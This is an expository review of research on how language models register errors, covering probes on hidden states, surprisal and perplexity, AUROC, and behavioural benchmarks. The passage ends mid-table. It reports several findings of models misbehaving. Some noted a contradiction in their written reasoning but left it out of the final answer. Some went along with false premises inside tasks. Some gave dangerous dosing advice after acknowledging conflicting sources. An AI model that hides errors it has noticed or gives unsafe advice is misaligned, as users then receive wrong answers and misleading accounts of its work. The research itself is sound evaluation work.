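# Error Detection Inside Language Models and in Their Output: What Probes, Surprisal and Similarity Measures Can and Cannot Show

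## What it means for a model to detect an error and not act on it

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes a language model's task as predicting the next word. A model translates a letter or works out a sum by making that prediction repeatedly. Some of what it writes is wrong, and it may also build on mistakes already in the text it is continuing. Researchers have looked for signs that a model registers such errors, both in its writing and in the numbers it computes before it writes. Several groups have found signs in the numbers where the writing shows none. They disagree about what those signs mean, partly because "detect" covers several different findings.

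A small constructed case helps to keep the findings apart. A school buys 17 blue folders and 25 red ones at 2 dollars each, and the problem asks for the total price. Below the problem stands the start of a solution: "17 + 25 = 43 folders." The sum should be 42. A model reads this and continues: "43 × 2 = 86, so the school pays 86 dollars." The multiplication is correct, the continuation contains no hedge, and the answer is 2 dollars too high. Five questions arise:

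1. Is there an error in the text?
2. Do the model's internal states differ from those it would have had without the error?
3. Can the model tell the correct sum from the incorrect one when someone asks?
4. Does the model mention the error unprompted?
5. Is the final answer wrong?

The sum 17 + 25 = 43 is wrong, and the continuation shows that the model did not mention the error and ended with a wrong answer. The model's internal states almost certainly differ between a text with 43 and one with 42, because the model computes them from the text. We still don't know whether the model can tell the two sums apart. To find out, someone has to ask it, for instance with a new prompt that shows "17 + 25 = 43" and asks whether it is correct, YES or NO.

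Even a correct NO would not show how the model arrived at it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) traces arithmetic error detection in four small models partly to components that respond to whether the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer. Such a check would pass the folder solution, which gives 86 as both the result and the answer.

A model can leave an error uncorrected in its written working and still give the right answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. In one run, the working carried the error through to a conclusion of 20 dollars, and the model then gave the correct answer, 18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55 to 78 percent of cases on a set of school word problems, and openly corrected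 the error in fewer than 6 percent.

An agent can also complete a task without correcting an earlier mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) let agents (models that act through software tools) resume tasks just after a mistake. In a simulated set of personal apps, 84 runs completed the task, but in 40 of those the original mistake, in some cases a duplicate payment, was still there at the end.

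### From text to next-token probabilities

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text, a feed-forward block processes what has arrived, and both add their output to the list. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat this running sum as a stream that every component reads from and adds to, the residual stream:

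state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model has computed for a given token after a given layer. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states.

Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the wrong 43 can change the hidden states at its own position and later ones, but not earlier ones. Researchers who look for its effects therefore read the hidden states at a later token, often the last one before the model's reply, or average them over the whole text.

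After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total to give the next-token probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if YES scores 2 higher than NO, it is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable.

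The program still has to pick a token, and under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable one. As Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the chosen answer therefore has, by definition, the highest probability of all the candidates. That probability may be low, which is a sign of uncertainty, but a model that judged its answer by these probabilities alone would never have grounds to prefer another.

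### AUROC, the usual yardstick

Most methods in this field produce a score, and researchers usually measure how well it separates texts with an error from texts without one by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The measure is common in medicine, and *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.

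Suppose a detector scores six solutions. The three with an error get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each faulty solution with each clean one gives nine pairs. The faulty solution scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If the detector flags every solution that scores above 0.5, it flags the ones at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and judges four of the six solutions correctly. If we add 1 to every score, it flags all six and judges only three correctly, which is no better than chance, but the AUROC is still 0.89 because the ranking has not changed.

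### Injected errors and own errors

The error in the folder problem came from outside the model. Many experiments inject errors in this way because the researcher then knows the place and type of the error and can keep an otherwise identical copy of the text without it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives another reason. When a model fails to correct its own mistake, it may lack the knowledge to see it or may have that knowledge and not use it, and the failure looks the same in both cases. Tsui therefore places the same error ("1 + 1", "The answer is 3") either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have the knowledge needed to see it.

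Ignorance is a much more likely explanation when the errors are the model's own. Tsui also showed models the mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, this time as if they came from the user, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Phan and colleagues' figures also support this explanation. On the unaltered word problems, wrong working was rare, and by their counts a correct answer followed it in only about 5 to 11 percent of those cases. The recovery rate was far higher after injected slips, as one would expect, because those slips mostly fell on problems the model could solve.

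A skill learned on injected errors may not transfer to errors that a model makes on its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on worked solutions in which an inserted error came with the remark "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested each model on new injected errors and on errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on error-free solutions. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 percent of the injected errors and 8 percent of the copy's errors. On four-digit multiplication, the corresponding figures were 83 and 20 percent for gemma-3, and 100 and 78 percent for Qwen2.5.

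Wu and colleagues designed their injected errors to be realistic. For multiplication, their generator reproduced at least 95 percent of a sample of natural errors token for token. The wrong digits alone therefore do not explain the drop, which they attribute to the contexts in which natural errors arise.

The difference between injected and natural errors is plainer for agents. An injected fault is usually a failed call or a missing confirmation, which an agent can hardly overlook. But Dokme and colleagues note that when an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system returns a success message. Their test uses natural errors for this reason, though most of the agents in it inherited a mistake from another model.

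### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

A score can be good at detecting errors in a text and still fail to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. Suppose that, of the three faulty solutions in the AUROC example, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, only the one scored 0.7 led to a wrong final answer. A score that predicted failure would rank that solution above the two that recovered. Here it ranks above one and below the other, so the AUROC for failure is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though the same scores detect errors with an AUROC of 0.89.

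Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found nearly this pattern in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, using an experiment similar to the folder problem. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, replaced an earlier step with a wrong one, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell corrupted problems from clean ones. The probe's AUROC for detecting corruption exceeded 0.98 in all five model variants. Its AUROC for failure, which they define as an answer that is wrong with the error and right without it, was between 0.47 and 0.53. None of the four standard models hedged in any of its 258 outputs.

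The failure figure needs some caution because there were few failures to predict. The models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even without the error, and an answer that would have been wrong anyway does not count as a failure.

Other probes are trained to predict failure directly. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's own solutions, labelled by whether the final answer was wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B it reached an AUROC of 0.95 from the complete solution and 0.79 from the first step alone, before any error appeared in the text. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model "conceals what it knows". But a score available before the error exists cannot be a response to that error. It is a forecast that may draw on whatever makes a solution likely to go wrong.

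### What each measure needs

Researchers use six kinds of measurement, which differ in where they measure the model and what materials they require. In the table, a clean copy is the same text without the error, and labels are a researcher's record of which texts or answers are wrong.

| Measure | What researchers record | Where in the model | Clean copy | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
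| Behaviour | Whether the model flags, corrects or repeats the error | Generated text | Only to see what the error changed | To score the replies | Text only |
| Surprisal | How improbable the erroneous token was (negative log of its probability) | Next-token probabilities just before that token | For comparison with the correct token | No | Token probabilities |
| Similarity | The angle between two hidden states | The same layer and matching position in two runs | Yes | No | Hidden states |
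| Probe | The output of a classifier trained on hidden states | A chosen layer and token | Often in training, not in use | Yes, to train it | Hidden states |
| Logit margin | The logit of YES minus the logit of NO | The final scores, at the point of answering | No | Only to test it | Logits |
| Intervention | The change in output after researchers alter a hidden state | A chosen layer and token, during the run | Often, as the source of the replacement state | Often, to find what to alter | Hidden states, to read and overwrite |

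Without a clean copy of the sentence for comparison, high surprisal might only mean that a word was rare. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares sentence pairs that differ only in a few pivotal tokens, and measures how much of the difference in surprisal falls on those tokens.

### Two opposite mistakes

The model that wrote the fluent "86 dollars" may still be able to add 17 and 25. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that failing a test always shows a missing ability, when something else may have caused the failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this point to an older distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion.

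*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives a clear example. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered YES every time. Yet its logit margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. All the margins were on the YES side of zero, much as adding 1 to every score in the six-solution example made the detector flag everything. Sometimes, however, the model has little information to act on. When the task was to track an ant's moves along long paths across a grid, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and a probe's was 0.58, both close to the chance level of 0.5.

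Conversely, a difference in the hidden states does not show that the model has detected an error. Changing "blue folders" to "green folders" would also alter the hidden states, and that is not error detection. Some differences are very easy to pick up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) damages input texts in ways such as misspelling or dropping words, and detects the damage with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 from the earliest layers, where the model has done little computation beyond taking in the words.

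A probe on the folder problem could likewise score well just by detecting whether the sum ends in a 2 or a 3. Goel and colleagues guarded against such shortcuts by testing their probe on types of error absent from its training data, and detection stayed above 0.91. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on a purely superficial cue, but it does not establish that the model uses the information when it writes its answer, and Goel and colleagues claim only that the error is decodable. How much a model must use a signal before it counts as knowledge is also contested.

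## Tests of behaviour: when models point out, ignore or repeat an error

Tsui's comparison of errors from the user with errors in the model's own reply uses a general method for testing whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. Researchers present the same error twice and change one thing: who appears to have made it, whether anyone asks for a check, or what else the request contains. A model that catches the error in either version has the ability to detect it, but a model that misses it both times may lack the ability or may not have been prompted to use it by either version.

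### The same error from the user and from the model

In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui applied this method to 14 open-weight models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. The errors come from three sets: 286 trivial questions such as 1 + 1, 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes by language models. The score is the share of items on which the model still ends with the correct answer, and the "blind spot" compares the scores for the two positions of the error:

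blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer on 65.2 percent of the word problems when the error came from the user, but on 1.9 percent when it was in the model's own reply. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, which is 0.97 here. A value of 0 would mean that the model did equally well in both cases.

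The formula is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many errors are involved. On the harder problems, the same model scored 18.1 and 2.0 percent. The blind spot there, 0.89, is almost as large as before, but the gap between the two scores is 16 points instead of 63, because the model seldom reached the right answer in either condition.

The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent, and reasoning models had almost none. These figures are for injected errors, and Tsui warns against treating them as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in use. The models caught only a small share of their own errors when these seemed to come from the user, but they may have had the knowledge to catch more.

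Tsui also counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However". On the word problems, models used 179.5 percent more of these words when the error was in the user's message than when it was in the model's reply. On the harder problems, they used 73.6 percent more. Tsui then added "Wait" after the erroneous reply and let the model continue, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. On the word problems, mean accuracy rose from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, close to the 88.1 percent for errors in the user's message.

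The training data may explain the blind spot. The median example contains no correction words in five common datasets for fine-tuning chat models, but 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent, although few of the examples were mathematical. This suggests that the blind spot was not simply due to an inability to do the calculations.

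However, adding "Wait" hints that something is wrong and keeps the model from ending its reply. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results do not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

### What else changes with the speaker

Moving an error from the user's message to the model's own reply also changes what would normally come next. A reply to a user who writes "1 + 1 is 3" will usually address the claim. But when the model has written "The answer is 3", its reply is already complete, and in Tsui's example it ends its turn. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

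In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", among an agent's own thoughts and ended every prompt with the same request to audit the reasoning. In some conditions, they repeated the claim verbatim before that request, as a user message, tool result or memory entry. A judge model counted the replies that explicitly rejected the claim. Repeating the claim raised the rejection rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7 percent of false sums after the audit request alone and 70 percent when the sum also appeared as a memory entry.

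Repeating a claim draws attention to it no matter who says it, so the researchers also repeated it inside the agent's thoughts, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Neutral tags that set the claim apart without naming a speaker raised the rate to 40 percent. Setting the claim apart therefore accounts for about 23 points of the 53-point rise for Qwen2.5-72B, and the memory label accounts for the other 30.

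The label changed what the models said much more than it changed their final answers. They often recomputed the correct result without mentioning the wrong one, as the reasoning models did in Phan and colleagues' experiment. Tsui would score such a reply as a success because the final answer is right, while Chen, Su and colleagues count it as a failure. The claim that a model "cannot correct itself" therefore means little unless the scoring rule is given.

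The advantage of the memory block also varied with the wording of the audit request, from 6.7 to 53.3 points across five versions, though each figure comes from only 30 problems. Chen, Su and colleagues suggest that models have little practice in treating their own earlier text as a claim they can reject. Their hidden-state data do not show whether this explanation is right, because a probe on the final layer could not predict which errors a model would flag.

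### Flawed premises, with and without a request to check

Another kind of test puts the error in the user's prompt and varies whether the prompt asks the model to check for one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, wrote 1,200 mathematics problems with a flaw, such as two conditions that contradict each other or a mistake in a partial solution. They gave each problem to 15 models with and without an instruction to look for errors in the premises, and counted a success only if the model identified the flaw. The table shows six of the models. Its last column compares output length on flawed and sound versions of the easy problems when the prompt did not include the instruction.

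| Model | Flaw reported unprompted | Flaw reported on request | Output length, flawed ÷ sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 1.12 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 2.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 1.75 |

Models were best at spotting direct contradictions and worst at spotting a mistake in a partial solution they had to complete, as in the folder problem. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for problems with images. Claude Sonnet 4 reported 8.4 percent of the errors unprompted and 39.1 percent when asked.

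The instruction may itself cause the detection measured in the second column of percentages. It states that an error is likely, makes finding one part of the task, and may prompt a check that the model would not otherwise have made. A higher percentage in that column therefore does not necessarily mean that the models had noticed the errors without mentioning them. The o4-mini figures show that the model can find most of the flaws, but not whether it had found any of them when it was not asked to look.

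Neither benchmark gives the same instruction with sound problems, so neither measures how often the instruction leads a model to report errors that do not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) includes such a control, though its test does not ask the model to check for errors. An on-device model correctly declined to answer 30.9 percent of 110 questions with a false premise and made up answers to the rest. It declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions, which means that its refusals did not come from general caution.

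*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on a chain of premises that contained a contradiction. Models without reasoning training usually followed the chain and answered True, and two larger ones failed almost completely. Reasoning models did better, but none reached the benchmark's 95 percent threshold. Four models, including Qwen3.5-9B, were better at catching the contradiction when it was near the final question than near the beginning. A model that compares all the premises with one another should catch it equally well in either position.

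The strongest recent models also raise false alarms. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a fault in a simulator invalidates the recommendation drawn from it and when the recommendation still holds. GPT-6 Astra was good at rejecting invalid recommendations from the start. Given a second turn to review its choices, it improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations it had wrongly abandoned. In the same review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices but changed 10 correct ones to wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong. Counting only the corrections would therefore overstate how much the review helped these two models.

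### Noticing an error and leaving it out of the answer

The output lengths in the table suggest that some flaws affected o4-mini even when it did not report them. On easy problems, it wrote more than twice as much when the premises were flawed, but across the benchmark it reported only 4 percent of the flaws unprompted. Length is weak evidence of detection, because a problem with inconsistent numbers may take longer to work through even if the model does not identify the inconsistency.

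The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 is more direct evidence. In one problem from Li and colleagues, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long and Mariah has used a quarter of a skein, which would be 91 yards, but the problem also says she used 182 yards. The model's reasoning returns to the mismatch several times, at one point reading "So that contradicts," and then treats the fraction as a distraction. The final answer gives a total of 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother and does not mention the conflict. No probe is needed to show that the model detected the error, because the detection is in the text. However, this is a single illustrative case. Li and colleagues suspect that o3-mini and o4-mini often do the same, but they did not measure how often any model does.

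Training may favour complete answers over objections to the question. If so, a model that leaves an error uncorrected may have learned to judge that the user doesn't want a correction, and that judgement should depend on the content of the request. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Correcting* with 300 false premises, such as the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. They presented each premise alone and then inside an ordinary task, with some background, a required format and an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the premises when they stood alone and 10 percent inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99 and 68.3 percent, and Qwen3.5-Plus corrected 98.7 and 79.7 percent.

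Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since the comparison uses the same premises and models. But the comparison does not show that the models noticed the error during the task and held back. They may not have checked the premise, or they may have followed the instruction not to comment. The 10 percent figure may also overstate the problem for a single request, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the task per premise, and the median number before a model went along with the error was between one and four.

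Chen, Lin and colleagues also added an instruction to check facts to the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 20.5 percent of 134 premises that it had previously left uncorrected. Permission to object therefore did not restore the correction in most cases. However, the task still discouraged comments, so the model's silence may show only which of two conflicting instructions it followed.

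### Acknowledging a conflict and answering unsafely

Sometimes a model mentions a problem but does not change its advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined this in retrieval-augmented models, which answer using documents that a search system supplies. They wrote six four-turn conversations and planted misleading documents in the search collection. Every retrieved document stayed in the prompt for later turns. In one conversation, the user says in the third turn that the sources on high-dose vitamin D seem contradictory and asks which are right, then asks in the fourth what dose to take.

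Yu and colleagues checked whether the third reply acknowledged the conflict and whether the fourth gave dangerous advice. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rates of both, at 51 percent for acknowledgement and 67 percent for dangerous advice. Mistral-7B had the lowest, at 12 and 18 percent. Within each of the four main models, dangerous advice was about as common after an acknowledgement as without one. Yu and colleagues call this a monitoring-control gap, meaning that the model registers the conflict but this does not determine its advice.

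The percentages are unreliable. An automated judge rated the danger, and it overestimated danger by a factor of 2.8 compared with human raters. A keyword list identified the acknowledgements, and the word "however" alone produced 41 to 68 percent of the matches. The main finding is better supported than the percentages, because in a sample where humans labelled both danger and acknowledgement, the danger rate after an acknowledgement differed from the rate without one by at most 2.2 percentage points in any of the four models.

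A more serious problem is that a model can acknowledge a contradiction without having compared the sources, because the user has just said that they seem contradictory. Prompts that told the models how to deal with contradictions made acknowledgements far more common but had mixed effects on safety. When the prompt invited uncertainty, Llama-3-8B's acknowledgements rose from 24 to 92 percent, and its danger rate, according to the automated judge, rose from 39 to 47 percent. The same prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate from 15 to 8 percent, according to the human labels. These models can evidently state that sources conflict without working out which of them to trust.

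Yu and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states from the third turn to predict whether the fourth reply would be dangerous. Its best accuracy was 64.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This does not establish their conclusion that the model represents the danger without using it, because the probe was trained only to predict dangerous replies and did not have to detect the contradiction to do so. Its accuracy also declined in later layers and was highest at layer 0, before the model has done much processing. At layer 0, the probe may be responding to the wording of the six scenarios, if some of them lead to dangerous advice more often than others. Yu and colleagues describe their evidence on mechanism as correlational.

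### Detecting, locating and correcting

"Self-correction" covers several abilities that can fail separately. In the folder problem, a model would detect the error by judging the solution wrong, locate it by pointing to 17 + 25 = 43, and correct it by arriving at 84 dollars. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities in three older models, using each model's own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 judged 81.5 percent of its 168 wrong solutions to be wrong but corrected 26.8 percent. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10.1 percent of its 148 wrong solutions to be wrong but corrected 29.1 percent.

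A model can correct more errors than it detects because the two figures come from separate prompts. The correction prompt asks the model to check each step and give a new solution if it finds an error. The new solution may be correct even if the model never finds the original mistake, so a successful correction is poor evidence of detection. The detection figures are also limited because Li asked only about wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100 percent, so the contrast between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku may partly reflect response bias, meaning how readily each model answers "incorrect" in general.

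Li did not directly score how well the models located errors, but gave each model its own guess at the faulty step as a hint. GPT-3.5's correction rate then fell from 26.8 to 15.5 percent and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1 to 12.8 percent. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek-Chat, made 8 corrections out of 30 with hints, up from 5. A wrong hint could easily mislead a model, so the result does not show that knowing an error's true location is useless. Chen, Su and colleagues summarise earlier work by Tyen and colleagues as finding that models can repair an error when given its true location but struggle to find it themselves.

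### Correct steps and a wrong answer

In the folder problem, a wrong step leads to a wrong answer, but Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found cases in which every step is right and the answer is wrong. They defined logical operators in truth tables, gave some of them invented names such as BLIF, and asked models to work out whether a chain of operations came to True or False. Claude Sonnet 4 gave wrong answers on 31 of 450 chains of seven operations. In all 31, the written steps were correct but the declared answer contradicted them.

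A second set of 300 chains produced 34 errors. A checking program found that in every one, the last step correctly came to True but the model then answered False. Because all the errors were of this kind, Rao and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to False in long chains. A model in Villuri and colleagues' test showed a similar bias, always answering YES. When Rao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to name each intermediate step and look up the matching row of the truth table, it made no errors on the 300 chains.

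They also showed the 31 faulty replies to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct value all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times, so the right answer was in the text and easy to read off. But the question directed the models to the decisive line, and neither was asked whether the declared answer agreed with the value there. The test therefore does not show that Claude Sonnet 4 could spot the contradiction unaided, or that it registered one when it wrote False.

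## Surprisal and perplexity: what the probability of an error shows

Behavioural tests record only what a model writes, while its next-token probabilities also cover the alternatives. Researchers can therefore look up how probable the wrong answer "43" was after "17 + 25 =" without asking the model to check the sum, which could hint that there is an error.

### From one token to a whole text

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the preceding text:

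surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, stresses that the term is mathematical and does not imply that the model experiences human surprise.

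When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) does. The same sum over a whole text gives the negative logarithm of its string probability, the term linguists use for the probability of the text.

Perplexity turns the average surprisal back into an ordinary number:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

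A text of 50 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 bits has a perplexity of 2³, or 8, which is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options at each step. If an error with a surprisal of 12 bits replaces a 3-bit token, the total rises from 150 to 159 bits and the average to 3.18, so the perplexity rises only to about 9.1. In a text of 500 tokens with the same initial average, the error would raise the perplexity from 8 to about 8.1. A correct but rare surname at 12 bits would have the same effect, so a reader cannot use perplexity to locate an error or to distinguish it from an unusual word.

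Researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the error. The method comes from the study of grammar, where a typical pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The best-known collection, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs. In the folder problem, the pair would be "17 + 25 = 42" and "17 + 25 = 43". If a model gave 42 a probability of 0.9 and 43 a probability of 0.01, their surprisals would be about 0.15 and 6.64 bits. The difference of about 6.5 bits means that the correct sum was 90 times as probable as the wrong one under the model.

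### Before and after the model reads the error

The model computes the surprisal of 43 after reading only "17 + 25 =". The same set of probabilities gives the surprisal of 42 and every other token, so a researcher can obtain the figure for 43 from a text that stops at the equals sign and contains no error. A high value shows that the model gave the error a low probability. It cannot show what the model did after reading the error, because the model computes the value before reading that token.

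A model that reliably gives correct sums a much higher probability than wrong ones still has information that would help it recognise a wrong sum. But it may not use that information once the wrong sum is in the text. Many of the models in the behavioural tests carried on from errors they could identify when asked.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained simple probes on the hidden states of 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In every model, some probes succeeded at the word that breaks the grammar and at the final punctuation mark, but there was no reliable signal in the hidden state just before the error. Surprisal is computed from that earlier state. The surprisal of "likes" in "These dogs likes", for example, comes from the hidden state at "dogs", where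 the sentence is still correct.

Surprisal is also a poor guide to how much a word changes the hidden states. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) measures how far each word takes the hidden state off the path set by the preceding words. In a collection of stories, the correlation between this measure and surprisal was only 0.044. The stories contained no injected errors, so this result does not show how errors affect the hidden states.

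To study the later effect through probabilities, researchers can measure surprisal on the tokens after the error. They add the same continuation to both texts and compare the surprisal of each word in it. For the folder problem, several continuations would be informative:

- If "Wait" has a lower surprisal after 43 than after 42, the error has made a correction more likely, even if the model would rarely write one.
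- If "86" has a lower surprisal than "84" as the final price, the model is building on the wrong sum.
- If neutral words such as "The school pays" have a higher surprisal after 43, the error has disturbed later predictions.

The last result would need a control, because almost any change to a text alters later predictions. One option is a third text with the correct sum "17 + 26 = 43", which contains the same number without the error. If the neutral words are more surprising only after the false sum, the number 43 cannot be the reason.

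The total surprisal of a text combines the two stages. A difference in surprisal on the unchanged tokens is usually a nuisance in grammar tests, but in a study of error detection it is the only part of the total difference that can reflect a response to the error.

### What the probability of a sentence says about its grammar

The most developed argument about what such differences mean concerns grammar. It starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's old objection that a sentence such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" can be grammatical and still very improbable. If so, a low probability does not show that a model treats a sentence as ungrammatical.

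Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer by splitting the probability of a sentence into two parts. A writer first has a message, *m*, and then puts it into words either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*)

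Hu and colleagues then make some simplifying assumptions. Each message has one grammatical wording, errors are rare, and the chance of an error, ε, is about the same for every message. For a grammatical sentence and a version of it with one error, the formula reduces to:

log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + constant

The constant reflects how many different errors were possible and how common the messages of similar sentences are. When we subtract the second line from the first, the message probability cancels and only the error's contribution remains. This works only if both sentences express the same message, so the method needs closely matched pairs.

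Suppose a common message has a surprisal of 30 bits, a rare one has 50, and a grammatical error adds 8 to either. The grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal in both pairs, with 30 bits against 38 and 50 against 58. But the ungrammatical version of the common message, at 38 bits, is far more probable than the grammatical version of the rare one, at 50, so no single cut-off could separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. In a real example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

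Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language. The first was that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because the sentences share a message. They were, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences were further apart in meaning. The second was that a larger difference in log probability would go with a larger difference in how acceptable people found the sentences. This also held, although in Chinese the correlation did not clearly weaken for less closely matched pairs.

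The third prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were pooled instead of compared in pairs. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 percent of pairs, which is the evidence that they have learned grammar. Across all sentences, the AUROC was no higher than 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. This result fits the theory but does little to confirm it, because a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly.

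*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much comparing sentences in pairs matters. On a set of Dutch sentences, Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability per token 86 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues ranked the same sentences without regard to pairs, the AUROC was 0.63.

### Evidence that probability cannot identify the type of error

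In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object that most minimal-pair studies include only one kind of fault. If every odd sentence in a test is ungrammatical, the test can't show whether high surprisal reflects bad grammar or oddity in general. They compare this to judging whether a dish is too salty from a diner's grimace, which too much oregano could also cause.

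They therefore took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. They measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. If surprisal were a specific sign of bad grammar, the ungrammatical ending should have raised it the most.

| Type of change | New ending | Rise in surprisal compared with the ungrammatical ending |
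|---|---|---|
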